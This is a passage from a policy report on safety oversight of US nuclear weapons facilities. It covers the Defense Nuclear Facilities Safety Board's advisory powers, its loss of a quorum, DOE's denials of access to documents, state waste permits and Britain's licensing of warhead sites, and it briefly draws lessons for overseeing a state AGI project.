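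The Board held the same view four years later. A speech published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) warned that licensing on the NRC's model could lead to lawsuits and delay vital defense work. It also said that the radiation safety record gave no reason for drastic change, that DOE and the Board had already improved public confidence, and that nobody had shown that adding two more regulators would save money.

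The last point is fair, since three small tests could not show the cost of regulating the whole complex. The Board was also right that a regulator able to stop weapons work would sometimes delay it. But this is true of any veto, so the argument amounts to saying that national defense is too important for anyone outside the program to have one. Supporters of a state AGI project would probably say the same. The Board also had an interest in the outcome, because regulation by existing agencies with licensing powers might have made the Board unnecessary.

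In March 1999, the NRC licensed DOE to store fuel debris from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor at a facility near Idaho Falls. The NRC called this the first license of its kind issued to DOE and said that it had dealt with many of the issues from the pilot. Congress had also made the NRC responsible for licensing a planned plant to make reactor fuel containing plutonium. These cases make it hard to argue that DOE could not function under a license, although storing fuel debris is very different from assembling a warhead.

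The military sometimes accepts an outside license too. Ponangi and Lutz report that the NRC is to license a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. When they wrote in November 2025, it was the only current Defense Department project confirmed for NRC licensing. But if a department can choose whether to seek a license, it can forgo one for a project it considers more urgent.

### State regulators and chemical waste

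States have gained power over federal nuclear sites through hazardous waste law. In 1984, a federal court in Tennessee ruled that DOE had to obey the national law on hazardous waste, which states can enforce through permits. The Federal Facility Compliance Act also lets states fine federal agencies that break that law. But the Atomic Energy Act keeps radiation safety at DOE's sites under federal control, so a state that regulates the solvents in a barrel of waste cannot set its own limits for the plutonium in it.

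In practice, it is hard to regulate radioactive material and hazardous chemicals separately, because some waste contains both. When EPA certified the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in 1998, it noted that DOE still needed New Mexico's approval before it could bury this mixed waste there. The state issued its permit in 1999 and is now trying to use it to change which waste goes into WIPP first.

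New Mexico wants DOE to remove old waste from Los Alamos, where 2,500 barrels sit under tent-like structures in an area with frequent wildfires. In a 2023 settlement, DOE promised to prioritize waste from New Mexico. But between 2023 and 2025 it sent WIPP 992 containers from Idaho and fewer than 200 from Los Alamos, according to state figures in KANW's *New Mexico advocates urge feds to move barrels of radioactive waste* (2026). Idaho had negotiated its own agreement with DOE.

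In April 2026, New Mexico published a draft of a new permit. KANW's *New Mexico environment officials mandate more legacy nuclear waste at WIPP* (2026) reports that the draft would reserve 55 percent of the disposal volume for old Los Alamos waste through 2031 and 75 percent from 2032. DOE would also have to move all waste from one disposal area at Los Alamos by July 1, 2028. DOE replied that it had already shipped more than 90 percent of the above-ground waste there and had increased shipments by 53 percent over the previous fiscal year. In December 2026, Rio Grande Sun's *Feds Tout Nuke Waste From Idaho to WIPP* (2026) reported that waste from Idaho was still arriving despite the pressure.

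In February 2026, New Mexico also said it would fine DOE up to $16 million for violating groundwater standards near Los Alamos. According to The Spokesman-Review's *New Mexico rebukes federal agency over nuclear waste at Los Alamos*, workers released water containing hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal, from cooling towers between 1956 and 1972. The chromium turned up in the regional aquifer in 2005 and under the land of San Ildefonso Pueblo, a neighboring Native American community, in November 2025. State and federal officials said the drinking water was safe.

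New Mexico announced this fine more than 50 years after the last release. Even if DOE pays in full, taxpayers will cover it, and the amount is tiny compared with the $1.7 trillion program to modernize the country's nuclear weapons. The permit gives the state more influence, because DOE needs somewhere to put its waste. But neither the fine nor the permit lets the state decide whether Los Alamos can safely make plutonium cores for new warheads.

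Washington State has a stronger position at Hanford because its Department of Ecology has agreed with DOE and EPA on legally binding cleanup standards and deadlines. DOE now wants to turn more of the tank waste into a concrete-like material. The state accepts some of this but has opposed one of the main projects, and DOE cannot simply overrule the state as it can a group of advisers. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that DOE reorganized the site's citizen advisory board without the state's agreement. Local groups and tribes used to nominate their own members, but the White House will now choose all of them. The board's chairwoman supported the change, saying that the need for consensus had kept the board from giving advice on the tank waste.

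The president cannot dismiss state regulators, a protection that federal regulators have largely lost since *Trump v. Slaughter*. State regulators answer to a governor and often to voters who live near the site. But their powers over federal agencies come from Congress, which could revoke them.

### Britain's warhead factories

Britain has gone further than the United States by licensing warhead production itself. Its civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has licensed Aldermaston and Burghfield, the sites in southern England where the country makes and maintains its nuclear warheads. The regulator sets conditions for how the operator handles nuclear material and can direct it to shut down an operation. The Ministry of Defence still controls warhead design and has its own nuclear safety regulator.

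This division of work answers part of the Safety Board's objection. An inspector can judge whether a building is strong enough, or whether workers are storing too much uranium in one place, without deciding what a warhead should look like. But some hazards depend on the design, and the civil regulator has to rely on the ministry for those. American law makes a similar division for the Safety Board, but the Board can only advise.

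### Whether secrecy was the obstacle

Secrecy did not prevent outside licensing in any of these cases. EPA could judge the salt, the seals and the contents of the barrels at WIPP without knowing how to build a bomb. Yucca Mountain stalled because of politics and money. New Mexico regulates chemicals at Los Alamos while the laboratory makes parts for nuclear weapons. Britain's warhead sites have outside licensing even though they are among the most secret places in the country.

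The American pilot is weaker evidence because DOE and the NRC did not test outside regulation at a weapons plant, where clearances and classified documents might have caused serious problems. But the Safety Board's published arguments were mainly about delay, lawsuits and cost, all of which an outside regulator could cause even at a site with no secrets. The people who ran the weapons program did not want anyone else to be able to stop it. If that was the real objection, giving inspectors security clearances would not have resolved it.

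Secrecy changes what kind of licensing is possible. At WIPP, opponents could read DOE's application, speak at hearings and sue EPA over the first certification. A regulator of secret work might have to do without all of this, and nobody outside would know if it had become too close to the operator. An AGI project's secrets would also be harder to separate from what an inspector needs to see than a warhead factory's. To judge whether a new AI system is dangerous, an inspector would probably have to study its capabilities, which might be what the government most wants to keep secret.

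## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the power to recommend

The weapons plants had plenty of safety advisers before 1988, but officials could ignore them. In the late 1950s, a panel of reactor experts called containment domes "essential" for the N-reactor at Hanford, which was to make plutonium for warheads. The government finished the reactor in 1963 without one. In 1966, another report recommended major safety reforms, and officials kept it from the public for 21 years. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared for the Safety Board, recounts both episodes. Witnesses cited them to Congress in 1987, during a debate over whether a new safety body should be able to give orders. Congress made the new body an adviser too, but required the Secretary of Energy to respond to its recommendations.

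### What came out about the weapons plants

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster made many Americans wonder about their own government's reactors, and better relations with the Soviet Union weakened the case for secrecy. Senator John Glenn of Ohio had been asking GAO to examine the weapons plants since 1980. GAO wrote 21 reports on them for Glenn and others between 1979 and 1987, and repeatedly called for safety oversight more independent of DOE. In 1987, Glenn became chairman of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee and could push a bill of his own.

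He had started with Fernald, a uranium plant in his home state. Hearings revealed that the plant had leaked more than 230 tons of radioactive material into a nearby river valley over three decades. Nobody could document what had happened to another 337 tons of a uranium compound.

At Savannah River in South Carolina, four reactors ran between 1979 and 1986 at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle in an accident. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission had raised a similar danger at commercial plants during licensing hearings in the early 1970s, but the Savannah River reactors had no such hearings. DOE reduced the power only in late 1986, after the National Academy of Sciences recommended it and a Senate committee began asking questions.

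Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, had a nearly catastrophic fire in 1969. DOE's own studies later found excess leukemia deaths among workers exposed to plutonium there. At Hanford, tanks held millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid, and hydrogen could build up in them if the ventilation failed. Robert Alvarez, an aide to Glenn, pointed out that a waste tank had exploded in the Soviet Union in 1957 and contaminated several hundred square miles.

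DOE's defenders conceded the pollution but denied that the plants were unsafe. They cited accident and injury rates and a decline in workers' radiation doses since 1974. They were right that a leaking waste pit and an overpowered reactor need different remedies. But injury rates are poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because a reactor with inadequate emergency cooling can have an excellent record until a pipe breaks.

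### Regulator or adviser

By May 1987, DOE itself accepted that it needed a permanent independent board, so the debate was mostly about the board's powers. One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. The NRC objected that it lacked the resources and had no experience with weapons production, and it wanted to keep civilian and military nuclear work separate.

Representative Norman Dicks of Washington State, where Hanford is, proposed a new agency whose head could suspend construction or operations if the public was not "reasonably protected". The board in Glenn's milder bill could not shut anything down, but if the Secretary of Energy rejected certain recommendations, the dispute would go to the president.

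The proposal for an advisory board won partly because the plants were in such bad condition. By late 1987, the N-reactor was shut and the Savannah River reactors, the country's only source of tritium, were running below full power. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive yield, and it must be replenished because half of it decays in about 12 years. Defense officials and their allies argued that a country unable to make tritium would be disarming unilaterally, and they did not want a safety body that could keep the reactors closed. The Board's general counsel, Richard Azzaro, said in 2008 that the assurance that the Board could not stop production had been crucial to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which controlled weapons legislation.

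The committee also complained that Glenn's bill did not clearly distinguish a small leak from an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. It worried that citizen groups might sue to make the Board pursue every minor risk, which could force DOE to spend money repairing old plants that it would rather replace. Congress responded by adopting the NRC's "adequate protection" standard and requiring the Board to consider whether its recommendations were technically and economically feasible. The Board therefore has to consider DOE's costs, even though it cannot make DOE spend anything.

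DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, argued that publicity would be enough to make a Secretary take the Board seriously. Glenn was less confident because much of what the Board and DOE would discuss was classified, so he wanted the president to review disputes. Congress kept presidential review only for an "imminent or severe" threat and a few other cases.

President Reagan signed the law on September 29, 1988. The next day, a memo from Du Pont, the company that ran Savannah River, came out at a congressional hearing. It described 30 serious accidents at the site's reactors. The weapons plants became a national scandal, and the *New York Times* published 85 articles about them in the last three months of Reagan's presidency. If the memo had come out a year earlier, supporters of a stronger board might have had more success. In 1989, Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment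 to give the Board enforcement powers, but the Board never got them.

The tritium emergency did not last either, because the Cold War ended and DOE could recycle tritium from retired warheads. By 1992, the strongest argument against a binding regulator had largely disappeared, but Congress left the Board as an adviser. The law had required the Board to report after five years on whether it needed more power, and by 1998 the Board was arguing against outside regulation.

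### Experts with subpoenas

The Safety Board (DNFSB) has five members. The president appoints them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, which the Atomic Energy Commission's members did not have to be. They may not work for DOE or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors.

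According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 active sites. These include DOE's weapons plants and its nuclear waste storage, such as the Hanford tanks. The Board does not oversee the Navy's reactors or any waste repository that the NRC licenses.

The Board can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. If a witness ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they still refuse. In its early years, the Board relied on cooperation and did not use its subpoena power.

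The Board gets most of its information from ordinary engineering work. About two-thirds of its roughly 110 employees have technical jobs. Some of them are resident inspectors, who live near the plants and watch operations at Hanford, Los Alamos, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The Board publishes the inspectors' weekly reports. It also investigates complaints. A letter to the Secretary of Energy (DNFSB, 2026) describes an investigation that began with workers' allegations about quality checks on safety components at Pantex. The Board sent DOE the results in October 2025, with 19 suggestions for improvement.

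### How a recommendation moves

A formal recommendation is the Board's strongest ordinary tool. In the statute as compiled by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, Congress set these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Secretary comments on the Board's draft | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| The Board publishes the final recommendation | "Promptly" after the Secretary receives it |
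| The public comments on the recommendation | 30 days from publication |
| The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| The public comments on the Secretary's answer | 30 days from publication |
| After a rejection, the Board reaffirms or revises its recommendation | No deadline |
| The Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days from the Board's notice |
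| The Secretary sends the Board a plan for whatever he has accepted | 90 days from publication of the final decision, plus 45 if he explains the delay to Congress |
| DOE completes the plan | One year, or longer if the Secretary explains the delay to Congress |

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation but takes all the time normally allowed, about 165 days can pass between the draft recommendation and the implementation plan, or about 255 days with the two 45-day extensions. DOE may start the work earlier, but it does not have to finish until a year after the plan, and it can miss that deadline if it explains why.

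Congress added the draft stage in January 2013, giving DOE a chance to correct mistakes before the Board publishes a recommendation. But it also lets the Secretary press for a weaker recommendation before the public knows there is a dispute. The same law required the Board to make specific risk assessments when it has enough data.

The Secretary can also accept a recommendation and later decide that carrying it out is impracticable because of the budget, or that it would affect DOE's ability to meet the year's weapons stockpile requirements. He must then report that decision to the president and Congress. Budget and stockpile needs are probably the reasons a Secretary would most often have for refusing a safety measure, so the law in effect provides a procedure for the most likely refusals.

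If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the draft stage and the usual deadlines do not apply. The Board sends its recommendation to the Secretary and the president at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary gives the president his view, and the president decides. The Senate committee's example of such a threat was the Savannah River reactors running beyond the capacity of their emergency cooling. But the statute sets no deadline for the president's decision, and work can continue until he makes one.

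### Why a Secretary might listen

The Secretary of Energy need not obey the Board but may still find it hard to refuse a recommendation. The Board publishes each one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so nobody at DOE can later claim not to have known about the problem. The Secretary must also answer personally, and so needs someone to explain the problem, even if a site manager has played it down for years.

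When DOE rejects a recommendation, it also has to give technical reasons that other engineers can check. If there is an accident, the committees that write DOE's budget will reread those reasons. Offenhauer attributes the Board's influence to this combination of expert advice and publicity. A federal appeals court also held that the Board does "considerably more than merely offer advice", because it has broad investigative powers and "forces public decisions about health and safety".

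The process works best when the Board's advice becomes part of DOE's own rules. In its early years, the Board reviewed how DOE checked that facilities were ready to start or restart work, and found similar weaknesses at Rocky Flats, Savannah River and the waste repository in New Mexico. In 1992, it recommended a common standard for these checks at every site. DOE eventually revised its internal order, and the Board closed the recommendation. DOE can enforce that order against its contractors, whereas the Board had no power to enforce its recommendation.

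The same pressure has a weakness, though. A Secretary who wants to avoid a fight will find it easier to accept a recommendation and act on it slowly than to reject it. Rejection causes an immediate public disagreement, while other officials may still be revising the plan that follows an acceptance when the Secretary leaves office.

### Accepted and unfinished

From 1995, the Board relied less on recommendations and more on letters requiring DOE to report on a safety problem. It issued 31 recommendations before 1995 and 14 from 1995 through 2002, while the number of these letters rose from 17 to 72. The Board explained that the letters usually got a faster response, while recommendations were more useful for problems that affected many sites.

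The Secretary accepted every recommendation in the Board's first two decades. This impressive record partly reflects what the Board chose to recommend. The Board and its staff talked to DOE constantly, and DOE often agreed to fix problems before the Board wrote anything formal. A board that wants to protect its authority also has reason to withhold recommendations it expects to be rejected. The informal fixes could be quick and effective, but the public often did not hear about them, which troubled some observers.

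DOE's record on speed is worse. In 1990, the Board recommended improvements to DOE's safety standards, and DOE accepted. The deadline for a plan is 90 days, but DOE took 51 months and five versions to produce one that satisfied the Board. John Conway, the Board's first chairman, called getting a satisfactory plan "a nearly insuperable task".

Later recommendations have also taken years to carry out. DNFSB's *Board Issues a Reporting Requirement for a Report from DOE*, an undated notice, concerns a recommendation from 2001. DOE's plan for it had reached a fifth revision, with more delays proposed, and the Board gave DOE 60 days to report on the risks of waiting. The Board made another recommendation, on DOE's nuclear safety requirements, in 2020. Sosson notes that the Secretary accepted it in 2021, but in April 2026 the Board was still waiting for documents DOE had promised in its plan.

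The DNFSB website describes formal recommendations as the Board's "primary product". When GAO reviewed the Board in September 2025, its latest recommendation was from January 2024. It concerned trucks carrying radioactive material within the Los Alamos site, where the contractor had not analyzed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. In fiscal year 2024, the Board also sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports, half of which required a reply.

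### The plutonium building at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, in a building called PF-4. Congress wants DOE to make 30 pits a year by 2030, and the laboratory is upgrading the building while continuing to work in it. An earthquake could cause a fire and release plutonium into the air.

In October 2025, the Board published a review of the safety analysis for PF-4. The Board concluded that DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety improvements to the building, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). DOE had delayed work on the sealed gloveboxes used to handle plutonium and on systems to prevent fires after an earthquake. Some of the safety analysis rested on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified", and some of those assumptions were not cautious enough.

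The Board and DOE also disagree about how to keep plutonium inside a building after an accident. The Board has long favored active confinement, which uses fans to draw air through filters. DOE prefers passive confinement, which relies mostly on the building itself. A passive system has no fans that can fail in an earthquake, but it may let unfiltered air escape. An outsider can't easily settle such a dispute, and the statute leaves the decision to the Secretary of Energy.

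The NRC shut five commercial reactors in 1979 because of doubts about earthquake calculations. At Los Alamos, the Board wrote that DOE and the laboratory "should consider prioritizing" safety projects. PF-4 may well be safe enough to run while DOE makes the improvements, but the Board could not have closed the building even if it had concluded otherwise.

Too much plutonium in one place can also start a nuclear chain reaction, and the burst of radiation from such a criticality accident can kill workers nearby. In January 2022, the Board required DOE to report every year on how it was preventing these accidents, because DOE had performed badly at times and often struggled to keep enough experts. DOE missed the report due on January 31, 2026.

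Meanwhile, DOE was trying to improve pit production. In August 2025, the acting head of DOE's weapons agency, NNSA, set up a team whose work included reducing some safety requirements and evaluating the analyses and controls meant to prevent criticality accidents. Some of those safety requirements may be excessive. The Board asked to see the team's draft plan by October and was still waiting in April 2026.

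### The rejected advice on tritium

Recommendation 2019-2 concerned the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Board worried that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose workers elsewhere on the site to tritium, as well as those inside the buildings.

DOE rejected the recommendation. The Board then used its binding power to demand information. In October 2023, it required DOE to report annually on its progress in upgrading safety systems at the tritium facilities and finishing related analysis. DOE was evidently making some improvements despite having rejected the recommendation.

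The Board could not make DOE protect the workers as it had recommended, but it could require officials to report their progress each year. This was a sensible way to keep attention on the issue, because the reports would give Congress and the public a record to compare with DOE's promises.

DOE did not deliver the report due on April 4, 2026. On April 30, Sosson's briefing for DOE listed Recommendation 2019-2 among the department's continuing nuclear safety priorities, along with the 2020 recommendation that DOE had accepted but not finished carrying out. The Board was still waiting for documents on both, and it was hard to see how much difference the Secretary's formal answer had made.

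### Cooperation and its limits

Supporters of the advisory model argue that people tell an adviser things they would hide from a regulator. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee in 1988, wanted the Board to assist DOE, and the committee's report on the bill repeatedly described the Board's job this way. A DOE engineer could admit a mistake to the Board without worrying that it would fine the contractor or close the plant. The Board also protected people who came to it in confidence. In 1990 and 1991, it held 15 public meetings, some in hotels near the sites, and its members offered to see workers in private.

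This kind of trust is valuable. Even with its licensing power, the NRC missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Weapons work is also unusual enough that the people doing it often understand its dangers best. If a veto made them defensive, the regulator could end up knowing less about those dangers.

But cooperation depended on DOE's leaders. James Watkins, who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, came from the Navy's nuclear submarine program and said that safety came first. He sent inspection teams to the plants and created a nuclear safety office that reported directly to him. Because Watkins already wanted much of what the Board had to offer, its early success is weak evidence of what it could do against a hostile Secretary.

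The Board contributed to its own later problems. According to GAO, two outside reviews in 2018 found that divisions among the Board's members had damaged morale and made people question whether it could do its job. The Board has since dealt with most of the reviewers' recommendations. An unanswered letter does not necessarily mean that a Secretary is indifferent to safety. Some DOE officials have cited the Board's vacant seats as a reason for not replying, though the Board maintains that the duty to cooperate applies even when seats are vacant.

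Watkins made his hardest decision before the Board got its first members in October 1989. That August, an attempt to restart a tritium reactor at Savannah River caused a temperature spike. Defense officials feared a tritium shortage, but Watkins postponed any restart until at least September 1990. A Secretary more worried about the shortage could have gone ahead, and even a fully staffed Board using all its statutory powers could not have stopped him.

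## The Safety Board's loss of members and access

The Safety Board can advise the Secretary of Energy only if it has members to vote on the advice and engineers who can find out what is happening at the plants. By mid-2026, it had only one of its five members, and DOE was denying the Board's engineers access to documents and meetings that had long been open to them. Congress had not repealed any of the Board's powers, and the White House was requesting more money for the Board than Congress had last provided.

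### Order 140.1 and the answer from Congress

DOE had tried to narrow the Board's access before. In 2018, it issued Order 140.1 on how its staff should deal with the Board. According to a DNFSB letter of April 29, 2026, DOE claimed in that order that it could decide for itself what the Board needed to see and could withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act allowed the Secretary to refuse information only to people who lacked a clearance or a need for the material. It also barred the Board from publishing "deliberative process information", a rule that would make little sense if the Board had no right to receive it. Since 2020, the Board and the Secretary have each had to report to Congress twice a year on every written request the Secretary denies, and the Secretary must give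 reasons.

DOE issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020, but DOE and the Board disagreed about what it meant. That October, GAO found that they had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles and recommended a written agreement, which the House Appropriations Committee also wanted. DOE and the Board signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement in June covering details such as access to site databases. But it isn't obvious who would enforce an agreement between two executive agencies if one of them stopped following it.

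### A quorum of three

The 2019 act also made vacancies on the Board more likely. Previously, a member whose term had ended could stay until a successor took office. Congress wanted more turnover after the 2018 reviews of the Board's internal divisions. From December 2020, members had to leave when their terms ended, unless their departure would leave the Board without its quorum of three.

This exception can keep a third member in office, but once the Board is down to two, it has no quorum to preserve and the next member whose term ends must leave. According to a DNFSB press release (2025), the Board lost its quorum on January 31, 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. That left Thomas Summers, who became acting chairman, and Patricia Lee. Summers's term ended on October 18, and Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, explained that he could not stay on because there was no quorum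 to preserve.

Replacing members is slow. Nomination and confirmation took more than a year each for Summers and Lee. A term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so a member confirmed late serves only part of it. Lee joined nearly two years into a five-year term. The 2019 act allows a second term only to members confirmed more than two years into their first, so she narrowly missed qualifying. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Lee's term ends in October 2027. If the Senate confirms nobody before then, the Board will have no members.

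### Who left the seats empty

The Board last had five members in 2017. It fell to three during President Trump's first term and stayed there for most of President Biden's, until a member resigned in October 2023. The Board then had no quorum until the Senate confirmed Lee in July 2024. Presidents of both parties left seats empty for years, although the Senate may have caused some of the delay.

The evidence is clearer for Trump's second term. The inspector general for both the NRC and the Board reported on November 19, 2025, that the Senate had received no nominations to the Board, which by then had lacked a quorum for almost ten months (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025). Trump had until April 16, 2026, to nominate a successor to Summers or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services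 Committee. The Board still had only one member in August 2026.

The vacancies may have been due to neglect more than hostility. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) puts the president's request at $45 million and 120 full-time staff, and argues that oversight must keep pace with rising weapons production. The White House had requested the same amount for fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $42 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). Whatever their cause, the vacancies took away the Board's most important powers.

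### What the Board can do without a quorum

Congress prepared for short vacancies with a 2022 amendment. The statute, published by govinfo, lets the chair use the Board's powers for up to a year after the Board loses its quorum, in consultation with another member. Before making a recommendation or opening an investigation, the chair must notify the congressional defense committees, wait 30 days and get another member to agree. The Board probably relied on this amendment in January 2024, when it issued its recommendation on trucks at Los Alamos without a quorum.

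The amendment was less useful in 2025. Summers and Lee could issue recommendations together from early March but had issued none by September, when GAO published its review. They sent DOE several letters in Summers's last days, including one with the results of the Pantex investigation. After he left, Lee had no other member to agree with her, so the power to make recommendations lapsed more than three months before the year was up.

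| Power | First year without a quorum, two members left | One member left, or more than a year without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Formal recommendations | The chair, if another member agrees | Nobody |
| New formal investigations | The chair, if another member agrees | Nobody |
| Reporting requirements that bind the Secretary | The chair, after consulting another member | Senior staff, under authority Summers delegated |
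| Public hearings | Allowed | Allowed by the statute, but Board officials told GAO they could not hold them |
| Inspections and technical reviews | Staff | Staff |

In an October 17, 2025 letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2025) announced that Summers would delegate some of his authority when he left, including the power to issue reporting requirements. DOE might be able to challenge this. The statute lets the chair delegate administrative work, such as supervising staff and spending money, but does not clearly allow an employee to issue orders that bind a cabinet secretary. It also does not address whether such a delegation remains valid after the first year without a quorum. The Board maintains that its delegations are lawful.

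It is also unclear whether Lee can issue subpoenas, which need the signature of the chair or a member the chair has designated. Nuclear News calls her the acting chair, but she signs her letters as "Board Member".

DOE officials told GAO in 2025 that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. By the following April, some were citing its lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering the Board.

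The Board's staff can still do useful work without a vote. They had warned DOE that cast-iron fittings in fire sprinkler systems can fail in an earthquake. In 2025, they checked the specifications for new buildings and asked about a plutonium plant planned at Savannah River. NNSA found the fittings in the plant's design, and contractors took them out of the design before any were installed. Such work depends on access to plans and documents, which became harder to obtain at about the time Summers left.

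### An exemption granted during the wait

Lee (2026) wrote in her January report to Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied the Board any information. But DOE could keep the Board out of a decision without a formal denial. The Board's staff were concerned about fire protection at an underground laboratory for subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA leaders were considering exempting the laboratory from DOE requirements for automatic fire suppression and for protecting people underground. NNSA's experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

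The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss this with NNSA, whose leaders conditionally approved the exemption during that time. They may have had good reasons, but the Board could not examine them before the decision, when its advice would have been most useful.

### The memo of March 10

On March 10, 2026, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's environmental cleanup office sent a memo to DOE field office managers. They wrote that field offices had sometimes complained that Board staff sought access beyond what the law allowed. They said DOE would cooperate fully with requests within the Board's authority, but that the Board was an advisory agency and DOE also had to protect the confidential deliberations of the president and the Secretary.

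In their memo, McConnell and Sosson said DOE would not give the Board draft standards or other "predecisional" material, because they believed the Board could review only standards already in force. They also said the Board had no authority over non-nuclear or non-defense facilities, and that its functions generally did not include the safety of the weapons themselves. Managers who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to provide nothing and refer it to headquarters and DOE's lawyers for a "formal review and determination". The memo would override DOE's existing orders until the department could rewrite them.

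In its April letter, the Board objected that DOE was again claiming the power to decide the Board's jurisdiction. The statute requires "prompt and unfettered access" to information the Board "considers necessary" for its work, and a dispute over jurisdiction is not one of the two permitted reasons for refusal. The Board also argued that Congress had settled the question of drafts in the 2019 act, and that DOE had accepted this in Order 140.1A and the 2022 memorandum. On weapons, it pointed out that DOE had left out the next sentence of the statute, which gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its other duties. The Board's acting general counsel had raised these objections with DOE and NNSA lawyers on March 18 and asked for a meeting, but had received no reply by the end of April.

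The Board has the stronger argument on access. If DOE could refuse any request it considered outside the Board's authority, Congress would have had little reason to list two narrow grounds for refusal. And if the Board sees a new safety rule only once it is in force, it can't help DOE avoid mistakes in writing it. DOE is right, however, that the Board's jurisdiction has limits and that its staff cannot give orders at a plant. An office in Nevada may also have legitimate reasons to remove unrelated material from a report before sharing it.

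### Eight refusals

In April, the Board had asked the Secretary to grant its overdue requests or formally deny them by May 30. By July 10, he had not replied. In a report to Congress that day, DNFSB (2026) described its problems with access as the most significant in its history and listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly denied since January:

| What the Board asked for | DOE's response |
|---|---|
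| A regular NNSA call with its sites about safety and operations | Only for NNSA and its contractors; the Board received the written slides |
| Nevada field office reports, including notices of facilities starting up | Supplied again after a break, with material on other facilities removed |
| A schedule of safety analysis work in Nevada | Supplied again after a break, with similar removals |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee | "Deliberative or pre-decisional" |
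| Planning meetings on buildings and equipment | Pre-decisional, and largely about facilities outside the Board's remit |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | "Intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| Meetings of the council that plans subcritical experiments | Board not invited, following an "internal review" |
| The schedule for those experiments | Contains information beyond the Board's mission |

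Some of these refusals are minor, and the Board still received part of the information in the first three cases. The refusal over the Pantex exemptions is more serious. NNSA had permanently exempted an existing area and a planned project at the plant from the rules on safety analyses and controls. The Board wanted to see the experts' reasons, but NNSA treated them as an internal matter.

The Board also listed requests that DOE had neither granted nor formally denied. One concerned electrical testers at Pantex, which workers use while assembling and taking apart nuclear explosives. Stray electricity from a tester could be dangerous, so the Board's staff wanted to review the testers' safety. They asked for 33 documents and held two sets of discussions with NNSA and its contractors. On March 11, the day after the memo's date, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review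 was within the Board's jurisdiction. By July, NNSA had not answered, and the Board told Congress it had been unable to conduct the review.

This case is harder than the exemptions because the testers check safety components inside the weapons. DOE could argue that this part of the review concerned weapon safety, which Congress excluded from the Board's functions. But the testers are also part of the safety program that protects workers at Pantex. The two agencies could have tried to separate weapon safety from worker safety instead of stopping the whole review.

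DOE's delays also made some requests pointless. In December 2025, the Board asked DOE for a list of regulations it might allow to expire. DOE did not supply the list, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations. The Board was also still waiting for a memo by the Secretary on removing from all of DOE's rules the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC proposed a similar change that July.

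### The missing site reports

The Board then stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports, monthly site reports and other technical reports while it worked with DOE on a "document sensitivity review process", according to a notice on its website (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*).

Some reports may well contain information that could help an attacker, so checking them is reasonable. But the Board depends heavily on publicity, and people living near the plants had used the reports to learn about problems there. While the reports were unavailable, Congress and the public would have found it harder to judge whether the dispute over access was affecting safety.

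### Project Velocity

On August 13, 2026, DOE announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 and cancelled four of the operating directives that cover its national laboratories, nuclear production plants and site operations. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray described the changes in a letter of November 20, posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They wrote that DOE said it was modernizing its operations by holding contractors accountable for performance instead of compliance with procedures.

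This can be a sensible way to manage contractors, since people can follow every procedure and still do poor work. But good results, such as the injury rates that DOE's defenders cited in the 1980s, are weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents. Kaptur and Murray were also concerned that DOE had eliminated standardized reporting of incidents and injuries, which could make it harder to tell how contractors were performing.

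The Board had little opportunity to comment on any changes to nuclear safety rules. DOE had stopped using its established system for sharing draft directives with its own safety experts and the Board. In March, the Board asked for the drafts and for an explanation of how it could review them, but DOE had not answered by July. DOE was also more than 18 months late with a new nuclear safety order it had promised in response to the Board's 2020 recommendation. It had never scheduled a briefing, due in August 2025, on how it would keep its own safety oversight adequate and independent during its reorganization.

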